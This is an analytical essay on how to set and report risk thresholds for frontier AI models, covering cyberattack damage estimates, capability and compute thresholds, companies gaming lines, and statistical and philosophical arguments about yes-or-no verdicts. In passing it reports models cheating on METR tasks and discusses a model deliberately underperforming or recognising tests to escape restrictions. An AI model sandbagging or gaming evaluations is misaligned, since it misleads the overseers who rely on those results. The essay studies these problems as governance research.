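| Model | Detections at a threshold of 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 48.2% | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 89.6% | 70.5% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.4% | 72.7% | 49.7% |

Kumarage and colleagues tried nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and the detection rate fell smoothly for every model as the threshold rose. If there were a gap in the scores, the rate would hardly have changed as the threshold moved across it. They conclude that choosing a threshold requires a judgment about acceptable risk.

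The ranking of the models depends much less on the threshold. The rank correlation between any two thresholds was above 0.95, so someone who only wants to know which models behave worse can mostly ignore the threshold. There are small exceptions, such as Qwen3-235B, which has the most detections at 0.3 but fewer than GLM-4.7 at 0.1 and 0.5.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution because two of the reported figures conflict. Kumarage and colleagues report that 48.2% of scenarios scored above 0.1, which requires at least one warning sign, but also that GLM-5 showed any warning sign in only 26% of scenarios. The two figures may combine the answers and the reasoning in different ways.

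Kumarage and colleagues do describe a bimodal distribution across models, with five detection rates below 36% and six above 46%. But there is a slightly wider gap between 59% and 71%, and gaps of this size are unremarkable with so few models. If the other nine models' rates were scattered at random between the lowest and the highest, the widest gap would average about 17 percentage points, compared with the actual 12.

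Even a real gap in these scores may not mean a gap in harm, because a model that shows twice as many warning signs won't necessarily do twice as much damage. Scores that rise smoothly can also hide a jump in harm, as in the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use as their main measure of hacking ability.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
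|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose gradually, while the number of full attacks went from none to several within three months. An attacker who gets stuck at step 31 may gain nothing, so the number of full attacks could be a better measure of harm. Anterola and colleagues treat the first full attack as a real change in what models can do, and draw their lowest line there.

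A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials, so a score of 0 out of 10 doesn't show that a model never succeeds. Anterola and colleagues don't want the verdict to depend on one lucky run, so a model crosses their line only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run is still enough to cross the line.

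A model is also more likely to succeed with a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens and acknowledge that a model with no successes at that budget might succeed with more. Whether a model "never" or "sometimes" succeeds therefore depends partly on how long the tester lets it keep trying.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. If the line were drawn at 40 hours, the model would fall below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. Counting cheating as failure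 makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly, but a low score that results from cheating may not reassure someone worried about danger.

### What can a line measure?

If there is no line in the data, someone has to choose one. The decision rule puts it at the break-even point, where releasing and restricting the system would cause equal losses. That point moves whenever the loss from restriction changes, so it would be awkward to write into a law, and regulators and companies use other measures.

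| Type of line | What it measures | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even point | Harm from release against the loss from restriction | 1 unit in the standard case | Needs estimates of both |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Limits in aviation and nuclear power | AI risk estimates are unreliable |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | OpenAI's High level | Ability is only part of the risk |
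| Compute threshold | Computing used in training | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act | Weak link to harm |
| Statutory harm | Size of an incident | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Doesn't say how likely is too likely |

Risk thresholds are common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, the regulator sets two thresholds with a wide band between them. A risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

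These limits apply only to harm, and benefits matter only when someone sets the level. A limit of 1 unit of harm therefore matches the break-even point only when restricting the model would lose 1 unit of benefit. The limit would forbid releasing a medical model that would do 3 units of harm, even if restricting it would lose 5 units of benefit. It would allow another model to do 0.9 units of harm, even if restricting that model would lose only 0.2 units of benefit. A regulator may still prefer a fixed limit, because the people who suffer the harm often aren't the ones who get the benefit.

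A compute threshold has the advantage that a company can forecast how much computing a model will need before training it, when its abilities can't yet be tested. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look. The filter also becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses in an example, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, both well below the EU's threshold.

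California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define how much harm is catastrophic. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws cover risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If those two thresholds are equally bad, they imply a value of about $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. But the definition sets no limit on the acceptable probability of such an event, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one.

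SB 53's limit also applies to single incidents. A model that contributed to one cyberattack costing $1.1 billion would be above the line, but one that contributed to a thousand separate attacks costing $50 million each would be below it, even though the total damage would be $50 billion.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues want to combine two of these lines. They argue for risk thresholds because harm is what people care about. A limit on harm can help a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and makes it harder to decide after the fact that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. It also lets developers replace an old safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays low.

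AI risk estimates are unreliable, partly because one model has so many uses. Companies also have an incentive to keep their estimates low. Testing what a model can do is difficult too, but it is easier than predicting what millions of people will do with it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, and use a risk threshold and a risk model to help set them. US nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to decide which safety measures are adequate.

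Suppose a regulator allows at most 1 unit of expected harm a year. Its risk model predicts that criminals would make 10 attempts a year with a new system and that each success would do 0.5 units of harm. If P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the expected harm is 10 × P × 0.5 = 5P, which reaches the limit when P is 20%. The regulator then looks for a test score that corresponds to a 20% chance of success and makes that score the capability threshold.

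The new line is only as accurate as the risk model. If criminals might make anywhere from 3 to 30 attempts a year, the limit on P could be anywhere from 67% down to 7%. But the regulator can debate that estimate before anyone has built the system, whereas a company that estimates the risk of a finished model already knows which answer would let it start selling. A line set early will need regular revision, though, because attackers and defences change.

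Koessler and colleagues don't want the decision to follow automatically from either threshold. They think risk estimates should help set capability thresholds without fully determining them, and can also be one of several considerations in a decision about release.

### Cyberattacks in dollars

Anterola and colleagues try to build the risk model that this approach needs. For each route to harm, they compare the expected harm with and without AI:

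Added harm = Σ [(attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product, without AI)]

They divide their starting estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage among ten routes. They then assume a model like Mythos Preview would add a certain percentage of new attempts on each route, with its own success rate. The table shows four of the ten.

| Route | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added damage |
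|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeover at large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

For phishing, the extra harm is 80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. All ten routes together add $67.9 billion.

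Anterola and colleagues chose most of these inputs themselves, and they set the no-AI figures so that the ten routes would add up to $500 billion. The rows are therefore not independent estimates, because if one is too high, another must be too low. The finding that 73% of the added damage comes from low-skilled, high-volume crime largely results from how they divided the total.

The 60% success rate is Mythos Preview's result on the simulated network, but a real company would have people trying to stop the attack. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied estimated success rates for the separate phases of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They don't resolve the difference, but using the lower rate would change the total little, reducing it to about $52 billion.

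A more important assumption is that existing criminals would not use the model, so the calculation applies the new success rates only to the extra attempts. If they also used it, and succeeded as often as the newcomers on the six routes where AI raises the success rate, the added damage would be about $164 billion.

Other changes would lower the estimate. It leaves out defenders who use the same model to find and fix flaws. If they prevented three quarters of the added low-skilled crime, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The $500 billion starting point also includes spending on defence. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. Because every figure scales with the starting point, using $16.6 billion would reduce the original estimate to about $2.3 billion.

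All of these results are above $1 billion, the reference point Anterola and colleagues take from SB 53. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because they add up a year's damage from many small crimes, while SB 53 concerns single incidents.

The harder problem is that this calculation doesn't lead to their capability threshold. Using the same assumptions about low-skilled crime for all three models, they estimate the added damage at about $50 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, $56 billion for one that completes it twice in ten attempts, and $68 billion for Mythos Preview. The estimate rises by only 12% between the first model and the second, and the first is already at fifty times the reference point.

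Their line doesn't depend on the dollar figures, so it may still be a sensible trigger for extra safeguards. But a regulator who applied Koessler and colleagues' method with a $1 billion limit would have to set the capability threshold much lower, probably at some level of help with phishing and fraud.

### Why biology yields no number

The same formula doesn't produce a figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can check their estimates against surveys and police reports, but there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and casualty numbers are hypothetical. Anterola and colleagues can still ask experts for estimates, but they have no past attacks to check them against.

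One approach breaks an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies together the chances of success at each stage. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where information is the main obstacle, and leading models already score close to the maximum on some of these tests. There is no good test for the stages where physical skill matters most, such as preparing a weapon and delivering it.

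Anthropic's trials, in which people write protocols with or without a model's help, come closest to testing the whole process. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the signal level of 2 that Anthropic had set. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the results have no confidence intervals, so the differences could be noise.

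Multiplying the stages can also understate the risk. If an attacker could obtain a material by any of three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Counting only one route would cut the estimate by more than half.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold that would apply when a model raised the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as 2, but only if the help came at the hard physical stages. They argue that help with planning leaves the overall chance unchanged. This is true only if attackers would have planned well anyway. If the chances of success at four stages are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.1%. Raising the first to 100% doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, as doubling any other would. A limit on the overall chance would avoid this problem.

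### One model, two verdicts

The same model can cross one type of line but not another. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking if it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that would help in an attack. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the result rather than the capability, and a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

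The wording gives no figure for "severe," so suppose it means $1 billion a year. By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, a model like Mythos Preview would add $68 billion if anyone could use it online and about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could. It would reach OpenAI's High level in both cases but Google DeepMind's threshold only in the first.

A company may also have no line. In April 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack and, according to Anterola and colleagues, also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking, so its policy didn't require any action.

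### Who should choose?

Experts agree more about the properties a good line should have than about where to draw it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had 166 participants out of 379 people invited in September and October 2024. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements, though many skipped some.

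Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce, with several types for different purposes. Most also thought a company should announce publicly when a model crosses a threshold. They widely agreed that training compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable, but disagreed about what role it should play. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold or how many levels there should be.

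The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues didn't directly ask participants whether they are, and they acknowledge that presenting 98 statements about thresholds may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. Some participants raised doubts anyway. The survey also took several of its definitions from Koessler and colleagues' paper, which Schuett co-wrote, so it isn't a fully independent check on that paper's proposal. The answers are also two years old and predate most of the models discussed here.

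### Staying just below the line

A line changes the behaviour of the people it applies to. Suppose safeguards that cost a company 0.5 units become compulsory at a test score of 50. A company whose model scores 51 can save 0.5 units by lowering the score to 49, even if those two points make almost no difference to the harm.

Participants in the survey worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, and so stay below a threshold. Some called compute thresholds gameable. A developer could, for instance, stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁵.

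The result also depends on the number of trials. A model that completes the simulated attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of staying below Anterola and colleagues' lowest line if testers run 10 trials, but only a 0.6% chance if they run 100. If a company could choose the number after seeing some results, it could nearly always get the answer it wanted for a model like this. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the number of trials, the token budget and the software around the model in advance.

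Companies can also move the line. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer only for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer can avoid a violation by writing a more permissive one. But a company can also have good reasons to change a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, taken literally, already covered Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It said this reading didn't match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, but an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a convenient change. It would help if someone outside the company had to approve the new wording.

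A model might deliberately underperform to stay below the line. Kumarage and colleagues test for this behaviour, among others, and point out that it could help a model escape the restrictions that come with a capability threshold. Their own results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GLM-5's detection rate was 56 percentage points lower than that of its predecessor, GLM-4.7, but they can't tell whether the newer model behaves better or is just better at recognising a test.

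### Increases too small to trigger it

A line can also fail when danger grows steadily and nobody is trying to evade it. Anterola and colleagues face this problem with automated AI research, where the worry is that AI systems will speed up the development of more powerful ones. They propose a limit on the rate of progress instead of trying to estimate the harm. A company crosses the limit if its models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

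A company's rate of progress is its gain on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks, divided by the time between models. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained about 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview then scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic didn't cross the line.

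The result depends on when a company releases its models. Suppose a company's new model gains 22 points in three months, which is 5.4 times the trend. If the company waits another month to release it, the rate falls to 4.0 times the trend, which is below the line. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date the model became available inside the company, but outsiders would often need an audit to learn that date.

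The trend must also come from a fixed period. If the rate of progress doubled every year and evaluators always compared it with the year before, they would find a ratio of 2 every time. After three years, progress would be eight times as fast as at the start, but the evaluators would not have recorded a crossing.

Even with a fixed trend, a company could progress at 4.9 times the normal rate indefinitely without crossing the line, making 3.9 years' worth of extra progress each year. A company that progressed at five times the normal rate for only three months would cross the line after making one year's worth of extra progress.

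A limit on total extra progress would deal with this better. Anterola and colleagues calculate that five times the trend for three months and twice the trend for a year, which is roughly Anthropic's threshold, each add one extra year of progress. If that were the limit, a company at 4.9 times the trend would reach it in about three months. Delaying a release would also help a company less. The model that gained 22 points would be 1.09 years ahead of the trend after three months and still 1.01 years ahead after four. By the same measure, Mythos Preview put Anthropic about 0.6 years ahead of the trend from Opus 4.5. The limit would also eventually catch very slight accelerations. A company progressing only 10% faster than the trend would reach it after ten years, and someone would have to decide whether that should count.

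## What does a yes-or-no verdict lose, and what is it good for?

Once someone has set a threshold, an evaluator can say in one word which side of it a system falls on. The evaluator usually knows much more, such as the system's score and how many trials it had.

### One verdict, three users

The mathematician David Blackwell proved a theorem in 1951 that applies to this choice. Anyone who has the score and knows the rule for turning it into a verdict can work out the verdict and act as they would have with the verdict alone. So whatever a rational user's prior and losses, having the score can't leave them worse off on average, and it may help. Blackwell also proved the converse, which is harder to prove. If one report is at least as useful as another to every possible user, someone could produce the second from the first by merging results or adding random noise.

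In the earlier example with five hazardous tasks, restricting a system caused a loss of 1 unit, and the best rule was to restrict any system that completed two or more tasks. Suppose an evaluator publishes only the verdict from that rule, and three organisations use it to decide which systems their staff may use. The possible harm is the same for each, but the first organisation has good alternatives and loses only 0.2 units by doing without a system, while the second loses 1 and the third loses 5. The table gives each organisation's total expected loss over 1,000 systems.

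| Loss from doing without | No information | Verdict only | Number of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 200 | 155 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 5 | 1,045 | 1,045 | 896 |

The second organisation loses nothing by seeing only the verdict, because the evaluator chose the cutoff to suit that organisation's losses. The verdict doesn't change what the other two do. Systems with a "no" still have an average expected harm of 0.23, which is high enough that the first organisation avoids them too. Systems with a "yes" average 3.0, which is low enough that the third still uses them.

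A few more categories would fix this. If the evaluator reported whether a system completed no tasks, one task, two or three tasks, or at least four, all three organisations would do as well as if they had the exact number. But the evaluator would have to know roughly what each organisation's losses were.

### How much information survives?

The loss is easier to measure when scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the evaluator labels the top share p of systems "dangerous". If z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve there, the share of the information that the label keeps is

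φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

This is the squared correlation between the label and the score. It also measures how well labels reveal a small change in the average score. For example, a government might want to know whether this year's systems are slightly more dangerous than last year's.

| Share labelled "dangerous" | Information kept | Labels needed to match 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
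| 10% | 34% | 292 |
| 5% | 22% | 446 |
| 1% | 7% | 1,394 |

Cohen's *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983) calculates how much splitting a continuous score into two groups harms statistical analysis, and Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) called the practice "a bad idea" in the title of a paper. *Reporting methods in studies developing prognostic models in cancer*, a review, compares it to losing a third of the data, which is about right when the two groups are equal in size. A "dangerous" label usually covers far fewer than half of all systems, so it loses more. Nearly every system gets the same "no", whether it scored just below the line or close to zero. Splitting the scores into three equal groups would keep the equivalent of 79% of the data.

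The review also criticises the artificial jump in risk at the cutoff. In the five-task example, crossing the cutoff by completing two tasks instead of one raises the expected harm from 0.40 to 1.42. Someone who knew only the verdicts would think it rose 13-fold, from 0.23 to 3.0.

These percentages describe what someone can learn from many labels, and they don't apply to every decision. The second organisation, for example, made perfect decisions with a verdict that left out most of the detail. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, guidance for cancer researchers, accepts that doctors need categories to make decisions but says that statisticians don't need them for analysis. An AI evaluator can also keep the scores throughout the analysis and apply a cutoff only at the end.

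### Did AI help beginners in the laboratory?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks to complete five tasks. A random half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

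The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so a yes-or-no verdict on whether AI helped would have been no.

That answer is less reassuring than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But few people finished, and the researchers calculated afterwards that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

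More detailed measures favoured AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They conclude that measuring progress step by step can reveal effects that counting successes misses.

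Anthropic used a doubling as the warning level in its trials of protocol writing. If the estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubled success on a typical task. A decision-maker who wanted safeguards whenever that chance was above 5% would add them after seeing the estimate, but probably not after hearing only that there was "no significant difference".

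The estimate has its own weaknesses. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after low completion rates had made the planned one uninformative, and choosing an analysis after seeing the data gives researchers more chances to find an effect that isn't there. The other statistical models they tried gave similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks. Getting further through the steps may also do no harm if hardly anyone finishes, although Hong and colleagues think people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. The study also tested AI models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their results as a worst case.

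### Who should turn evidence into a verdict?

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists should make this kind of decision at all. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that they can't avoid it. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists who accept hypotheses therefore make ethical judgments as part of their work.

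Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor might want to give it to children, while a vet might want to give it to pet monkeys. If the chance of live virus is 0.5%, say, the batch might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who calls it "safe" fails the doctor, and one who calls it "unsafe" fails the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it gives the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey's solution is to give both of them the probability and let each decide. (He also allows for a separate verdict for each use.)

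The three organisations in the first table are in the same position as the doctor and the vet. An evaluator who publishes a single verdict chooses one cutoff for all three organisations.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.5%, he wrote, is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, so the problem comes back. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that even with such a theory, his view would be hard to put into practice. Both difficulties are serious for AI, where even the prior may be little more than a guess.

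Values also influence which evidence exists. AI companies put great effort into testing whether their systems could help someone make biological weapons, because an attack could be so deadly. According to Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, people who share Jeffrey's view can accept this, because they only want to keep values out of judging how far the available evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks that even this is impossible in climate science, because the computer models behind the probabilities reflect years of choices about which predictions matter most. Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates, since modellers may make such choices for practical reasons, like which code they already have.

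Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers have to report. A coarse scale may have no category that matches what the adviser believes, and a yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest scale possible. Suppose an evaluator thinks the chance of danger is between 3% and 8% but has to call it "low" (below 5%) or "medium" (5% to 20%). "Low" might wrongly reassure people and "medium" might wrongly alarm them, so the choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

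The obvious alternative to a yes-or-no verdict is to report a range, such as "between 3% and 8%". Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can always weaken a claim until it is as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic, even if that means saying only that something is possible. He points to guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest level, scientists give a full probability distribution, and at the lowest they say that they understand the process poorly.

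*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, objects that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims. Someone also has to choose how far to weaken a claim. If a red team gets no harmful output from 520 independent prompts, it can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 174, or with 99.9% confidence that it is below 1 in 76. The second claim is safer to make, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether the rate is below 1 in 100. Betz would let the red team publish both, each with its confidence level. That works in a technical report, but a one-line summary can include only one.

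AI companies already make the kind of claim Betz recommends when they say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Such a claim is easy to defend because it is weak, so a reader also needs to know what the company has ruled out.

The dispute is mostly about whether hedged reports can be free of value judgments. None of the four argues that a plain "safe" or "dangerous" follows from uncertain evidence alone. Even Betz accepts that an unhedged answer depends on a choice of error rates that the evidence doesn't settle. An evaluator who publishes a verdict should therefore say what cutoff it used and why.

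### What a fixed line can do

Some actions are all-or-nothing. Jeffrey observed that someone who tries to skate on thin ice can't arrange to fall only partway in. A developer can't partly publish a model's weights, so at some point someone has to decide yes or no, but the evaluator can still publish the score behind that decision.

A better argument for a line is that people can agree to it before they know whom it will affect. Suppose the loss to society from restricting a system is 1, as it was for the second organisation. Rivals would also take sales worth 4 from the developer, which is a loss to the developer but not to society as a whole. If the developer sees the full results of the five-task test and decides for itself, it will treat the loss from restriction as 5.

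| How the decision is made | Restricted systems | Loss to society per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best line | Two or more tasks | 450 |
| Line one task too high | Three or more | 520 |
| Line one task too low | One or more | 635 |
| Developer's own judgment | Four or more | 738 |

Even a badly placed line does better here than a fully informed developer with the wrong incentives, provided the developer can't move the line or cheat on the test. With a smaller conflict of interest, the developer's judgment could do better than a badly placed line. For example, a developer that would lose only 1 unit in sales would restrict systems that complete three or more tasks, for a loss of 520.

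Statisticians have a similar reason for fixing cutoffs early. In *Categorising continuous variables*, Altman (1991) criticised cancer researchers for deriving a cutoff from the same data they were analysing. He accepted several ways of grouping patients, as long as the researchers specified the method without looking at the data. Simple cutoffs can also be useful when data are scarce. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, a study of a coronary care unit, defends preset yes-or-no thresholds, arguing that more flexible models may be unstable when few patients have the outcome being studied. AI disasters are rarer still, so a complex formula for predicting them may be no more reliable than a cutoff.

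Outsiders can also check a clear line. If the rule is to restrict any system that completes two of five named tasks, an auditor can repeat the test. A developer's claim that the chance of danger is 4.5% and not 5.5% is much harder to check, and a single accident wouldn't prove it wrong. But a yes-or-no verdict is not always easy to check. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a system "provides significant help to attackers", though either could confirm a graded result such as "completed three of five tasks".

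Rival companies may need a yes-or-no threshold to coordinate. In the earlier example of two companies with equally capable models, the total loss was 5 if both released, 2 if both withheld and 6 if only one withheld. Even a company that wants to minimize the total loss should withhold only if it expects the other to withhold too.

Suppose both companies read a public report that puts the chance of danger at 7%. If one withholds its model at 5% or more and the other at 10% or more, only the first will withhold, for a total loss of 6. They would have done better without the report. If they had agreed on a common threshold beforehand, each would know what the other meant to do. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which concerns a single user, because these companies' losses depend on each other's actions.

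### Does a rule have to be yes or no?

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes when a law's content is settled from how detailed the law is, two features that are easy to confuse. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast is a standard. Either kind of law can be simple or complicated.

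Rules typically cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Suppose it costs 60 units to work out a good rule for AI systems, and judging a system individually costs 3 units more than applying the rule. The rule is cheaper only if it covers more than 20 systems. There are few frontier models and each differs from the last, so standards look attractive on cost. But a court judges after the harm is done, and a developer who can't predict the judgment may take the wrong precautions. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out in advance how it applies to them.

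A simple rule will also treat some cases wrongly. A speed limit forbids a careful driver from doing 60 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 50 in fog. A more detailed rule can reduce these mistakes and still be fixed in advance. A tax table does this by setting different taxes for different incomes, and an AI law could similarly require stronger safeguards for each extra hazardous task a system completes. Auditors could check compliance with such a schedule, and rivals could rely on it. Most of the advantages of a bright line therefore come from fixing it early and stating it clearly, and two categories are necessary only when there are two possible actions.

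### When the evaluator wants a particular answer

Blackwell's theorem compares reports whose relation to the evidence is already fixed. It doesn't cover cases where the person writing the report cares what the reader does with it.

In the standard case, a regulator restricts any system with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer has a perfect test and openly chooses what counts as a pass, but the regulator sees only whether each system passed. Of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The developer can pass all the safe systems and 45 of the dangerous ones. Exactly 1 in 21 of the passing systems is then dangerous, so the regulator has no reason to restrict them.

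The total loss is 1,000, of which 945 comes from the dangerous systems that passed and 55 from restricting the rest. The regulator would have had the same loss if it had ignored the test and restricted every system. With the full results, the loss would have been 100. The developer didn't lie, but it got all the benefit of the verdict because it chose the cutoff.

A coarse report can also be the best a regulator can get. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the true value. The regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to equal the danger, while the developer wants it to be 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact reports, a developer with a danger of 60 would report 50. If the regulator added 10 points to correct for this, the developer would subtract another 10, and exact reports would soon become worthless.

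A report of just "high" or "low" can still work. Suppose the developer says "high" when a system's danger is above 70 and "low" otherwise. The regulator sets safeguards at 85 for "high" and 35 for "low", the average danger in each group. If the danger is 80, the developer wants safeguards of 70, which is closer to 85, so it honestly says "high". If the danger is 60, it wants 50, which is closer to 35, so it honestly says "low". The regulator's average error falls from 25 points with no report to 14.5. In this example, the developer has no reason to be honest on any scale with three or more levels. Economists call this kind of unverifiable communication "cheap talk".

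The two examples call for different remedies. If an auditor can check the underlying scores, the regulator should ask for them, and Blackwell's result applies again. If nobody can check them, a more detailed form may only give the developer more to misreport. Letting the developer choose the cutoff is a mistake in either case.

### Publishing the estimate and the verdict

An evaluator can publish both the verdict and the evidence behind it, such as the number of tasks completed. The three organisations could then use that number, while a law or an agreement between companies could depend on the verdict. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge can do harm if it creates unjustified confidence or is so hesitant that overstated claims take its place. Publishing an estimate helps prevent unjustified confidence, and a clear verdict leaves less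 room for overstated claims.

Publishing both has drawbacks. A developer whose system is just over the line will argue that the difference is within the margin of error, and may be right. In the example with two companies, each might see that a system had barely crossed the line, suspect that the other would ignore the verdict, and release its own model. A legal duty to withhold would remove much of that doubt, but a voluntary agreement might not survive such a close result.

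A biased evaluator can skew a published estimate as easily as a private one, so it is better to publish the number of trials, the number of successes and the scoring rules along with any probability calculated from them. Readers with a different prior can then calculate their own probability. Even partial details help. For example, Anthropic's comparisons between recent Claude models let outsiders see differences that the official verdicts did not show.

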